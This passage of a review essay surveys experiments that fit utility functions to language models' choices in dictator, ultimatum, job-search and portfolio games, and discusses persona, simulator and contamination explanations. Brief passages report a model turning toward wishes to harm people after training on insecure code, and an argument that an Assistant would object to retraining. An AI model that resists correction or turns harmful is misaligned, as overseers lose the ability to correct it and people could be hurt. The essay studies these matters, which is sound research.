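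In another mask, a landlord decides how much to reduce a tenant's rent. OLMo 2 recommended a reduction of about 22%, Phi 4 about 16% and Gemma 3 about 13%. The two generous models became less generous with this story, while the one selfish model rose from zero. A single value of a for each model does not predict these changes. The models might instead have answered with whatever discount seemed normal for rent.

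The masks change more than the wording. A pot that "must be divided" belongs to nobody yet, while the trader already owns the currency and the landlord the flat. Someone willing to split a windfall could refuse to sell their own property at half price without contradicting themselves. Most of the masks are also phrased as requests for advice, a format that had already lowered several models' offers. Cook and colleagues see the masks as increasing the social distance between the players, which reduces giving among people too. They add that finding the masks took a lot of trial and error, so the results show that offers can be changed, but not that anyone could have predicted by how much.

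The second method was to give the model a persona, a character to speak as. The researchers drew 60 from a set of synthetic Americans with ages, jobs and home towns, and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The choice of persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for every other model. The others mostly kept to their usual offers and changed the justification, so the fitted function still described their offers quite well. When Mistral Small 3.1 spoke as an accountant called Kathleen, it offered 45% and credited her professional values.

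The third method, *steering*, changes a network's internal activity along a chosen direction to see how its output changes. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of currency-trading prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". They computed a direction, which they call a control vector, from the differences in internal activity within the pairs. They then added more or less of it while the model played the ordinary dictator game. Steering towards "rationally optimizing" moved offers towards zero, and steering the other way moved them towards one half. Even Gemma 3 began to share when the steering was extreme.

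This result supports the fitted function more than the masks do, because a direction found in one game changed behaviour in another. But the direction came from explicit instructions to be selfish or fair, so adding it may work much like adding such an instruction to the prompt. The result doesn't show that the same internal activity produces the even splits when nobody intervenes.

### Patience in a job search

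If a fitted function usefully summarizes one game, it should also be possible to fit one to a more complicated choice. Cook and colleagues chose the economist John McCall's standard model of job search. Each day, an unemployed worker gets one wage offer. The worker can accept it and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse it, collect an unemployment benefit for the day, and wait for a new offer tomorrow. The worker also has a fixed chance of dying each day.

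How long a worker should wait depends on their discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar tomorrow. Ignoring the risk of death, a wage w earned forever is worth w + δw + δ²w + …, or w/(1 − δ). The worker should accept if this is at least the benefit plus δ times the expected value of searching again tomorrow. This rule gives a lowest acceptable wage, which is higher for a more patient worker. Cook and colleagues offered each model a range of wages, looked for the wage at which it switched from refusing to accepting, and inferred δ from it.

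The calculation makes sense only if there is such a switching point and it lies above the benefit, since nobody should take a job that pays less than unemployment. Gemma 3 nearly always had a clear switching point. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, accepted almost everything, and essentially none of its choices fit the job-search model. Every model produced some switching points that no δ could explain. The exercise is therefore more informative than the dictator game, where almost any behaviour would have fitted.

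Where an estimate was possible, the average δ mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.8, which is extremely impatient for a daily choice. With a δ of 0.5, a dollar in a week is worth less than one cent today. The estimates were also unstable. For a given model and wording, their standard deviation was typically 0.2 to 0.3 as the benefit, the wages and the risk of death varied. Changing the story from a job offer to an offer to buy a financial asset lowered Mistral Small 3.1's estimate from about 0.64 to 0.18 and raised Phi 4's from about 0.20 to 0.58.

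Another reason to doubt that these numbers measure patience is that the job-search prompt tells the model, "Your objective is to maximize your lifetime income", and the asset versions set similar goals. A worker with that objective should discount future wages only for the chance of dying before earning them, which the researchers had already taken into account. The correct δ is therefore close to 1, and a model with a δ of 0.5 has fallen well short of its instructions. The model may have been impatient, or it may have done a difficult calculation badly. If δ were stable, a forecaster could use it without knowing which explanation is right, but a developer who wanted to fix the behaviour would need to know.

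### Fitting risk attitudes to portfolios

Buchanan and Foster avoid some of these problems. They use many different trade-offs, they ask the model only to choose the portfolio it prefers, and they read the logits directly for seven of their twelve models. Each menu offers two investment portfolios, and the model answers "A" or "B". Each portfolio has an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return may vary. The portfolios come from a grid of 170, with returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

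The fitted function is V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, R is μ² plus the square of the standard deviation, and β is now the aversion to risk. Suppose a safe portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one returns 15% with a standard deviation of 50%. R is 125 for the safe portfolio and 2,725 for the risky one. The risky portfolio's expected return is 10 points higher and its R is 2,600 higher, so the model should choose it if β is below 10/2,600, or about 0.0038.

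All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a β of 0.0031 and should lean towards the risky portfolio. Google's Gemma 4 had a β of 0.0045 and should lean towards the safe one. How strongly a model leans depends on a second fitted number, κ, which converts differences in V into differences in logits. A useful summary should give definite forecasts of particular choices. At a temperature of 1, β and κ together imply that Qwen takes the risky portfolio about 65% of the time and Gemma 4 about 8%.

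#### Why the match with random utility is no evidence

The identity between sampling and the random utility model holds for any network, so it is not a sign that language models have utilities. The reason it holds is easy to illustrate with alarm clocks.

Suppose each token has a clock that goes off at a random moment, with an average rate of exp(uᵢ/τ) for token i, where uᵢ is its logit and τ is the temperature. The chance that a given clock goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. Picking the token whose clock goes off first is also equivalent to adding random noise from a particular distribution to each logit and picking the highest total. This is true wherever the logits come from, so an untrained network with random weights would match the random utility model as perfectly as GPT-4o does.

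The evidence has to come from comparing menus, because some choice of values will always reproduce the model's probabilities on any single menu. Finding that the same β and κ reproduce them across hundreds of menus is informative, and for the open-weight models they did so quite well. The function explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the logit differences, after the researchers removed the effect of which portfolio came first.

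#### Six tests of stability

Before fitting anything, Buchanan and Foster checked six properties that a stable ranking should have. Each score runs from 0 to 1:

| Property | What it requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the labels on the menu | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.00 |
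| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios don't run in a circle | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference | 1.00 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models did very well where the answer depended on the portfolios themselves, but badly on features that should make no difference. GPT-4o scored 0.009 on reflexivity, meaning it almost always picked the same label when the two portfolios were identical. Gemma 4 had the lowest independence score, 0.12, which is what a model would get if adding a worse third option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about fifteen.

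If a model favours one portfolio by a thousand to one, a fifteenfold change in the odds still leaves that portfolio the clear favourite, so the rankings could mostly hold while the strengths of preference shifted. Buchanan and Foster argue that the position effect is harmless, since it doesn't matter which of two identical portfolios a model picks.

The paper's appendix suggests that this is too generous. It reports a test in which seven open-weight models saw the same pairs of portfolios in both orders, and it counts how often a model chose the same position both times, regardless of which portfolio was there. This never happened when one portfolio was plainly better, but it happened in 14% of pairs in which more return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs that the fitted function valued equally. Predicting that a model will take more return for less risk doesn't require β. Predicting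 the trade-offs does, and the order of the options decides about one in seven of those choices.

#### Installing a risk attitude

Developers may be able to reduce these failures by fine-tuning. Buchanan and Foster trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to make the difference between the logits of "A" and "B" equal κ times the difference in V at the target β. They also penalized it for favouring a position and for changing its odds when a worse option appeared. On new menus, the trained model's β was 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045, and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, which means near indifference to risk. Reflexivity rose from 0.84 to about 0.99 in both cases.

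The as-if view is strongest here because training built an existing utility function into the network, and the model's behaviour on new portfolios followed from it. Someone who delegates investments to this model can use the function to predict its choices without settling whether it cares about risk.

### Generosity or fear of rejection

A utility function can predict a model's offers well even when researchers mislabel the motive it represents. In the ultimatum game, for example, a player may make a large offer out of generosity or to avoid a refusal. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play this game with pots from 10 to 10,000 dollars. The models either played for themselves or advised a person, and the opponent was either a person or another AI.

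Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the pot for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to 68% for a small Llama model. A larger Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, offered another AI about 92% of a 10-dollar pot when it played for itself and about 7% when it advised a person. In an early version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig call offers well above half the pot an "Altruistic Mode" and equate it with benevolence.

The Fehr–Schmidt function cannot produce offers of more than half, except by chance, as long as its penalties are positive, because such offers cost the proposer money and make the split less equal. They are not a sensible precaution against rejection either, since a responder with the same kind of function would accept an even split. As the responder, Llama 3.3 was willing to accept about 10% on average. When it played for itself as the proposer against another AI, it gave up about 96% of what it could have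 earned if the other AI had been willing to accept the same offers as Llama 3.3.

The reasons the models gave suggest a different explanation. A Mistral model advised a person to keep 1 dollar and give away 9 in order to "maximize the likelihood of having a non-zero distribution". Many other replies treated a refusal as the main danger. In the abstract of the revised version, Araujo and Uhlig write that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk", which makes them a sign of excessive caution rather than benevolence. Araujo and Uhlig warn, though, that the reasons a model states don't reliably show how it arrived at its offer.

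A better way to separate caution from generosity is to have the same player play both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. Any extra amount it offers in the ultimatum game is a response to the threat of rejection. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) did this with ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They adapted the instructions of an experiment in Northeast India and used pots from 20 to 200,000 rupees, with 300 answers for each game and pot.

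For some models, the comparison works as intended. With 20,000 rupees, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave away 13% as dictator and offered 37% as proposer, so about two thirds of its offer seems aimed at avoiding refusal. DeepSeek-R1 gave essentially nothing as dictator and offered between 2% and 6% as proposer. Its written reasoning was about how little it could offer without a refusal, so even that small offer was probably not generosity.

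Half of the models did the opposite. For example, GPT-4 gave 49% of 20 rupees as dictator, when the other player had no say, but offered 17% when the other player could refuse. No mixture of generosity and fear of rejection explains this, because the threat of rejection is a reason to offer more. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models did not understand the difference between the games.

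The instructions are another possible explanation. Both versions tell the model that it will earn most by giving as little as possible, advice that the original experiment included to elicit low offers. The ultimatum version adds a whole paragraph arguing that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero. The longer argument may have influenced GPT-4 more. To rule this out, the researchers would have to give the same amount of advice in both games, or none.

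The comparison also casts doubt on the dictator offers that Cook and colleagues collected. Their prompt lets the second player refuse, and only near the end does it explain that the dictator then keeps everything, so until that point it reads much like an ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by saying that offers of that size are "commonly accepted", although a refusal would have left it better off. Some of what the fitted function records as aversion to inequality may therefore come from trying to avoid a harmless rejection. A prompt that gives the second player no move would help to distinguish the two.

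### How far the forecasts reach

A function fitted to a model's answers can help predict that model's answers when the amounts change but the wording stays the same. Cook and colleagues found that offers hardly depended on the size of the pot, so OLMo 2's offers for small pots can be used to predict its offers for larger ones. How well the function predicts answers after other changes varies from model to model, and the only way to find out is to change one feature at a time.

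Buchanan and Foster did this by describing the same portfolios in their usual sentences, in a compact list, and in sentences with neutral synonyms. Gemma 4's β was 0.0045, 0.0044 and 0.0050. For the safe and risky portfolios described earlier, these estimates imply that it takes the risky one between 1% and 15% of the time, so the forecast is a safe choice with all three wordings. For Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning, β fell from 0.0091 with the usual sentences to 0.00015 with the compact list, which changed it from one of the most cautious models in the study to one nearly indifferent to risk. Its implied chance of taking the risky portfolio rose from 37% to 55%. A company that measured this model with full sentences and then deployed it in software that sends compact lists would have the wrong forecast.

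Letting a model reason before it answers can matter as much. When Buchanan and Foster did this, β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2, an older Google model. The effect of position grew in all four models they tried, so an estimate based on single-token answers shouldn't be used for a model that reasons before answering.

Merely repeating an instruction can change a model's offers. The ultimatum game prompt that Polachek and colleagues used begins by telling the model to respond as if it were human. In a second version, the only change was that they repeated this instruction near the end. Using regression, they estimated that the repetition raised offers by 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and lowered them by about 7 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It made almost no difference for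 GPT-5.1.

Cook and colleagues suggest that organizations run "preference audits", in which they give a model familiar economic tasks, estimate the goals its behaviour implies and track them over time. Given these results, auditors should use the deployed system's own prompt, including its role, layout and order of options, and repeat the test whenever any of these changes. Buchanan and Foster installed a risk attitude in a model and tested it on new portfolios, but in the usual wording, so a bank that presents its investments differently would have to test the model again.

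## The view that the choices belong to a character

Several researchers think of a language model as something like a novelist, who can write both generous and miserly characters without revealing what the novelist would do with the money. In their view, a game measures the preferences of whichever persona the prompt calls up, which for a chat model is the Assistant by default. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, was generous as Player A in the dictator game but advised Player A to give almost nothing. The two answers look inconsistent if they express the same preferences, but on this view they could express the preferences of different personas.

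### A network that can write anyone

Language models learn from text by people who disagree. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a network trained to predict such text sometimes infers what an author believes, wants and intends, and uses this to continue the text. Andreas sees no reason to expect the network as a whole to hold a belief on a point those authors disputed, because the beliefs belong to the authors it models. The same reasoning applies to desires, since the training text includes both misers and philanthropists.

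In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a network trained on prediction to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a person pursuing a goal. In one sense, janus wrote, "the network doesn't 'want' what the things that it simulates want", since it would simulate someone with opposite goals just as readily.

Shanahan and colleagues made a similar case in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the chatbot's character is unsettled in the same way, and that each new word narrows down which character is speaking.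 If a model gives away 2 dollars in one run of an economic game and 5 in the next, the two runs may have produced different characters. In that case, a β fitted to both runs would describe neither character.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply these ideas to chat models. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They think one can reasonably attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a story, even if attributing them to the network would be a mistake.

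When applied to economic games, the argument runs as follows:

1. In pretraining, a network learns to infer what kind of person is writing and to continue as that person would.
2. Post-training makes the Assistant the default, but the network still works by producing characters.
3. The prompt of an economic game tells the network which character to produce.
4. The number in the reply is what that character would choose.
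5. So any preference that the number reveals is the character's.
6. The same network would produce a character with the opposite preference just as readily, and nothing in its training gave it a reason to favour either.
7. So the network has no preference about how the money is divided.

According to the role-play version of the objection, which stops at line 5, the game may have measured a preference, but that preference belongs to the character the prompt called up. The simulator version continues to line 7 and includes the further claim that the network has no stake in the outcome.

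The ability to play any character doesn't establish line 7, because a good actor can play a miser and a philanthropist equally well and still have views about money. janus replies that an actor behind the characters is an extra assumption, and that there was no evidence for it. During pretraining, the network only predicts text that already exists. It never acts on anything, and nobody evaluates the consequences of its output, so nothing in this training would lead it to develop wants of its own.

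### Inferring an author from the text

To test the idea that networks infer an author, Andreas made up an encyclopedia with three kinds of authors. Some believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles contained ten statements by a single author, with no label identifying the author. Andreas trained a small network on these articles and had it write new ones. About a third were consistent with the first kind of author, a third with the second, and the rest only with the third.

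Andreas then trained a *probe*, a simple model that reads a quantity from a network's internal activity. Halfway through an article, the probe identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's internal state to its average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's statements 89% of the time. The network had therefore inferred the kind of author and used that inference when writing, although no single set of beliefs described all its output.

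The encyclopedia was a toy example, designed so that guessing the author would help. But Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues on 82 million real Amazon reviews. A single unit in their network tracked whether a review was favourable, and raising or lowering its value changed the tone of the text the network wrote. Much larger models can plausibly also infer whether a character is generous, but it is much less certain that they can infer that this character would give exactly 3 dollars out of 10.

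### What post-training changes

Marks and colleagues present several kinds of evidence that chat models still work by producing characters. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a purely pretrained network might, instead of writing a poem.

In some experiments, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the code was essentially the same. The persona selection model can explain the difference. Someone who secretly inserts security holes is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is only following instructions, so the two kinds of training select different characters. Training on considerate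 answers might similarly select a character who splits money evenly.

This evidence supports the role-play version more than the simulator version. janus's argument assumes that the network never acts during training, which is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers score the model's own answers. This removes the main reason for thinking that chat models couldn't have wants of their own, but it doesn't show that they do. Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to networks without such training and said it was unclear how the training would affect their metaphor. Marks and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has produced expert chess and Go players from networks that started out random and had no human characters to draw on.

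### The parts that experiments hand out

The earliest ultimatum-game prompts were explicitly stories about other people. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) gave models a short story in which one named person offers another a share of 10 dollars, and had the model complete the second person's decision. It used 10,000 pairs of names, and one model's answers varied systematically with the characters' titles and pronouns. Readers would take "Ms. Wagner rejects the offer" as the character's decision, not as a sign that the model itself dislikes unfairness.

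Later prompts replace Ms. Wagner with "you", but many still describe a person. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) tells the responder that it is participating in an economic experiment and that the tokens "have real monetary value". It uses the same prompt in the baseline condition, where agents are given no personality, so even the supposedly neutral agent is cast as a paid participant.

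Other researchers are less specific. The dictator in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) is "a decision maker" paired with another player. The baseline in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing the Assistant, because its system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant". The user then proposes a game and makes the model the Responder. Together with the "human decision maker" of the GPT-3.5 budget study and the advisers described earlier, these prompts give the model at least four different characters to play, and researchers have reported all the results as facts about language models.

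Prompts therefore often literally select a character. This claim is weaker for the helpful-assistant prompt, which names the character the model would have played anyway.

### Selfish personas in the ultimatum game

If the choices belong to the character, changing the character should change them. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues tested this in *When artificial minds negotiate* (2026), using 17 open-weight models and more than 400,000 decisions. They gave the models personas that differed in the Dark Factor of Personality, which psychologists use to describe how far someone pursues their own gain at other people's expense. At the lowest of five levels, the prompt read, "You prioritize fairness and cooperation over personal gain". At the highest, it described someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests and may enjoy others' suffering.

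As proposer, the model had 40 euros and chose between an even split and keeping 32. Fair offers fell from 91% at the least selfish level to 42% at the middle level and 17% at the most selfish. For comparison, they fell from 90% to 34% among about 2,000 people who had completed personality questionnaires. In a smaller experiment by Ferraz and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always made fair offers at the two least selfish levels and never did at the other three. The middle persona "balance[s] self-interest and the interests of others", so a faithful portrayal would surely have included some fair offers.

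As responder, the model could accept or reject an offer of 8 of the 40 euros. The personas had a smaller and less regular effect on this choice. Acceptance rose from 69% at the lowest level to 92% in the middle, then fell to 75% at the highest. Five models accepted every offer. Yet the models' stated reasons became steadily more self-interested in both roles.

The responders are hard to compare with people because Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves about the human results. They write in their introduction that people who are more selfish accept unfair offers more often, but in their results section they write that such people accept them much less often.

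In the 2025 working paper, Ferraz and colleagues interpreted the patterns as "prompt-driven regularities rather than genuine motivational processes". In the published version, they say that the models wrote in line with the personas without a corresponding change in motivation. They suggest that personality has more influence in ambiguous situations, and that the responder's choice between 8 euros and nothing leaves little room for it.

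The descriptions may also explain the responders' behaviour. A fair-minded person who avoids harming others has a reason to reject an unfair offer, but also a reason to accept it, since rejection costs the proposer 32 euros. A ruthless person has a reason to take the 8 euros, but someone who enjoys other people's suffering might give them up to hurt the proposer. The descriptions imply a much clearer choice for a proposer than for a responder, so a model playing its part well could have produced the same uneven results.

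Ferraz and colleagues also tried stronger descriptions with five of the models. They told the most selfish responder that taking 8 euros was "objectively better" than taking nothing, and described the least selfish as feeling compelled to respond to unfair treatment even at a cost. With these descriptions, more selfish personas accepted more often, and the correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to 0.46. But prompts this explicit nearly dictate the answer, so a model needs little more than reading comprehension to follow them.

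Models can also play a trait consistently but inaccurately. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) reports that models told to be more agreeable accepted more unfair offers, as agreeable people do. Models told to be more open to experience accepted fewer, although people who are more open tend to accept more. The prompted character seems to reflect what the model associates with the trait's name, which may not match how people with that trait behave.

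Cook and colleagues gave models personas with no stated attitude to sharing, and these hardly changed most models' offers. Offers from real people with different lives vary a good deal more. So the choice followed the character when the prompt described how selfish the character was, and otherwise mostly stayed at the model's usual offer. The pure role-play version doesn't explain where that usual offer comes from. It could belong to the Assistant and persist under every persona, or it could be a habit of the network that has nothing to do with characters.

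Ferraz and colleagues' baseline condition can't separate these possibilities. In that condition, the researchers told the models not to play a role or adopt any values, but if the persona selection model is right, a chat model that stops playing other roles goes back to being the Assistant.

### A coin toss outside the Assistant's turn

The simulator version makes the stronger claim that the network doesn't favour any character's preferences. Marks and colleagues tested something close to this by looking at text that the Assistant doesn't write. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who is tossing a coin, cut off just before the result. The Assistant must work out the probability of rolling a 7 with two dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails.

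A network only predicting a user's report of a fair coin should give heads and tails about the same probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks the model liked and disliked, swapping which side of the coin went with which task. The model still tended to favour the outcome that led to the preferred task. The pretrained network that Anthropic had turned into Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

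Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network may have adopted the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. Dumas, in a short forum post, suggests that the persona influences the text even outside its own turn. In any of these cases, the preference extends beyond the Assistant's lines, which is a problem for the claim that the network is indifferent.

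However, the example compares a harmless task with a horrifying one. Marks and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a chat. A general aversion to dangerous text could therefore explain much of the coin result. A test for fairness would use a coin that decides between an even split and a 90–10 split. Suppose a model always splits evenly when it plays as the Assistant, but gives each outcome of the coin a 50% probability. The simulator version would then still be plausible for preferences about money.

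### Whether the Assistant is only a part

Defenders of game experiments can accept that a model plays a character and still want to know what that character prefers. Most people who use a chat model deal with the Assistant character, so its preferences are the ones that affect them. Marks and colleagues note that if the Assistant would rather not help with harmful requests, one can predict that it would also object to retraining that made it comply.

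Some evidence suggests that consumer chatbots have fairly stable defaults in the ultimatum game. Gu's *Is AI Becoming More Human?* repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment on five of them, and all offered between 30% and 47% of the pot, whereas some earlier models had made extreme offers. But a stable character need not have a settled view on every subject. *the void*, an essay by nostalgebraist, argues that developers began with a very incomplete description of the Assistant. A company may specify in detail that the Assistant should be honest and helpful without deciding what it should do with 10 dollars.

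A stronger reply is that a character that controls everything a system does is no longer just a role. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung 2026) reports an argument for this by the philosopher David Chalmers. If a network never drops a character and always behaves as that character would, describing it as role-play does not help us predict or explain its behaviour any better. In Chalmers's terms, the network *realizes* the character, meaning that it has the character's desires, at least in the sense in which having a desire depends on how well attributing that desire explains behaviour.

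Berger and Dung point out that how persistent the character must be is an open question, and some philosophers would also want to know what happens inside the network. The evidence that game preferences persist is mixed. OLMo 2 split evenly under three wordings of the dictator game, as it should if the preference is lasting, but not in the story about a landlord.

#### The self-modelling reply

Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind the persona selection model, questioned Chalmers's distinction with an example quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*. If someone in a transcript asks John F. Kennedy when he was born, a model will write that he was born in 1917. Lindsey asked why we should say that the model realizes the Assistant when it would be odd to say that it realizes Kennedy.

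*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* answers that the Assistant describes the system far more accurately than a character such as Kennedy does. A model that took itself for Kennedy would soon find that it couldn't telephone his wife or sign a cheque, and its knowledge of so many programming languages might be hard to explain. A model that takes itself for an AI assistant really does have users, files and programs to run. Training in which a model acts and sees the results should favour an accurate picture of itself, so the model may be representing what it is instead of playing a part. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* makes a related argument, treating a model's outputs as actions whose results feed back into its predictions.

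This is a good reason to treat the Assistant differently from Kennedy, but it gives little support for treating the fairness results as evidence of what the model wants. Even according to the essay, some of the Assistant's traits are arbitrary, because nothing in the model's experience counts for or against them. Its attitude to 10 imaginary dollars is probably one of them, since nothing happens after it keeps the money or gives it away that could correct its picture of itself.

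#### People in roles

People also change their choices with their roles. A trustee may invest a client's savings cautiously and bet their own on horses, and an economist can attribute both choices to one person who cares about doing the job properly. The graduate students who bought only crisps to satisfy GARP were also playing a role. So a choice that depends on a role may still reveal something about the chooser.

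An economist can, though, compare the choices a trustee makes at work with those the trustee makes outside it. Nobody knows what would count as a chat model's choices outside a role, since it answers as the Assistant even when the prompt gives it no role. If the Assistant's choices were stable and explained how the model took on other roles, there would be a fair case that the Assistant was the one choosing.

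### Varying prompts, personas and stakes separately

Berger and Dung warn that role-play is hard to test, because a good enough role-player behaves just like the agent it portrays, and because different researchers mean different things by the term. The views do make different predictions, however, if an experimenter changes the wording, the persona and the stakes one at a time:

| What changes | The preference is the prompted character's | The network has no stake either | The Assistant owns the preference |
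|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | Offers change only if the new wording suggests a different character | Same, and a coin toss in the user's turn stays at 50–50 | Offers stay near the model's usual one, and the coin toss may lean towards it |
| Persona only | Offers follow the persona | Same, and a ruthless persona is as easy to sustain as a fair one | Offers drift back towards the usual one, especially in long conversations |
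| Stakes only | Offers change as they would for that character | Same, and real consequences for the model have no further effect | Offers respond to the stakes in much the same way under every persona |

The self-modelling reply also implies that a model that represents itself as an AI should make steadier choices when the payoff is something it could actually receive, such as being allowed to pick its next task, than when the payoff is in dollars.

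Existing experiments often change several of these at once. The adviser wording of the dictator game changed both the model's role and its stated objective. Ferraz and colleagues isolated the persona much better, but always used a pot of 40 euros. Three wordings, three personas and three pot sizes would make 27 combinations. Running each a hundred times would take 2,700 answers, a tiny fraction of the number Ferraz and colleagues collected. Applying the same probe under every persona could then help show whether the model's usual preference is still present when it plays someone else.

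Combining the changes would be more informative than making any one of them alone. A ruthless student and a ruthless billionaire should both keep most of a large pot, but only the student has much reason to care about 40 euros. If a model makes the same offers for both at every amount, it is probably responding to the word "ruthless" rather than working out what either person would want.

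## The view that the choices repeat published findings

A model that plays a fair-minded character must have learned what counts as a fair offer. Textbooks, lecture notes and decades of journal articles describe the prisoner's dilemma, the dictator game and the ultimatum game. They give the rules, the best play for a selfish player and the choices people made, and a model's training text very probably includes many of them. A model that offers 40% in the ultimatum game may simply be repeating published findings from its training text. Researchers call it *contamination* when the training data contains a test, its known results or close descriptions of them.

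Researchers use classic games because they can compare a model's choices with published human results, but those results are also likely to be in the model's training data. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tested nine models on well-known experiments about fairness, risk and delay so that they could compare the fitted utility functions with published human ones. They reworded the original prompts and checked that each model could work out the payoffs, but they still could not rule out that the models were repeating the original studies. A model that can work out that offering 4 of 10 dollars leaves 6 may still be repeating an offer from its training data.

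### Three routes from the literature to a choice

The literature could shape a model's choice in at least three ways. The model may repeat a published result it recalls, such as the average ultimatum offer. It may recognize the game and make the move usually associated with it, such as defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma because textbooks explain why players do so. Or it may have learned from reports of how earlier models played. Since 2023, many papers have reported that chatbots split money evenly, and a model trained on those papers could treat an even split as what an AI does.

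These possibilities predict different behaviour. A model that recalls human results should reproduce them, including how people's choices change during a long game. A model that follows a script should make the conventional move even when the payoffs no longer favour it. If models learn from reports about earlier models, newer models should make similar choices to older ones, even where people choose differently.

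Small models, at least, don't seem to simply recall human averages. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models on five classic games. Only one model's ultimatum offers came within 5 percentage points of the human average of 40%, and no model's dictator gifts came that close to the human average of 28%. In another game, four players repeatedly decide how much of 20 points to put into a common pool, which benefits the group but leaves the contributor with fewer points. People contribute about half at first and about 15% by the tenth round. Eight of eleven models also started near half, but none ended near 15%, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. The decline is well known, so a model repeating published findings should have reproduced it. The models could have started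 near half without knowing the findings, because half is an obvious first choice.

### Gao and colleagues' less familiar game

In an early attempt to avoid contamination, *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) used a game that fewer people had written about, the 11–20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 is the natural starting point, 19 is the best reply to 20, 18 to 19, and so on. The request therefore indicates how many steps ahead a player has thought. People most often ask for 17, which is three steps from 20.

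In early 2024, Gao and colleagues gave the 11–20 game to eight models, all long since superseded, a thousand times each. The more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, so they seemed to think less far ahead than people. Yet other researchers had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the much better-known beauty contest game, where the winner is whoever guesses closest to a set fraction of the average guess. When Gao and colleagues then asked the models to write out the rules of both games, the models succeeded 75–100% of the time with the beauty contest and almost never with the 11–20 game.

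The models may have done better in the game they could recite because they remembered it, or because it was easier. Some models also misread the rules of the 11–20 game. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, sometimes assumed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more.

Gao and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving models the published results. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could look up the 2012 paper, their requests moved closer to the human ones. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the human choices and reasons in that paper, its requests were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Exposure to a published finding can therefore make a model's choices look human in the same game. These results don't show whether ordinary training had this effect on any particular model.

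Gao and colleagues warned that their results could change once models had learned the game or read their paper. In Bin Tareaf's later benchmark, larger Qwen3 models made requests closer to the human pattern, and the largest came very close. By 2026, the original paper was fourteen years old and the one by Gao and colleagues had been online for two years. The larger models may have reasoned better or remembered more, and we can't tell which from the match with people alone.

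### What recognition proves

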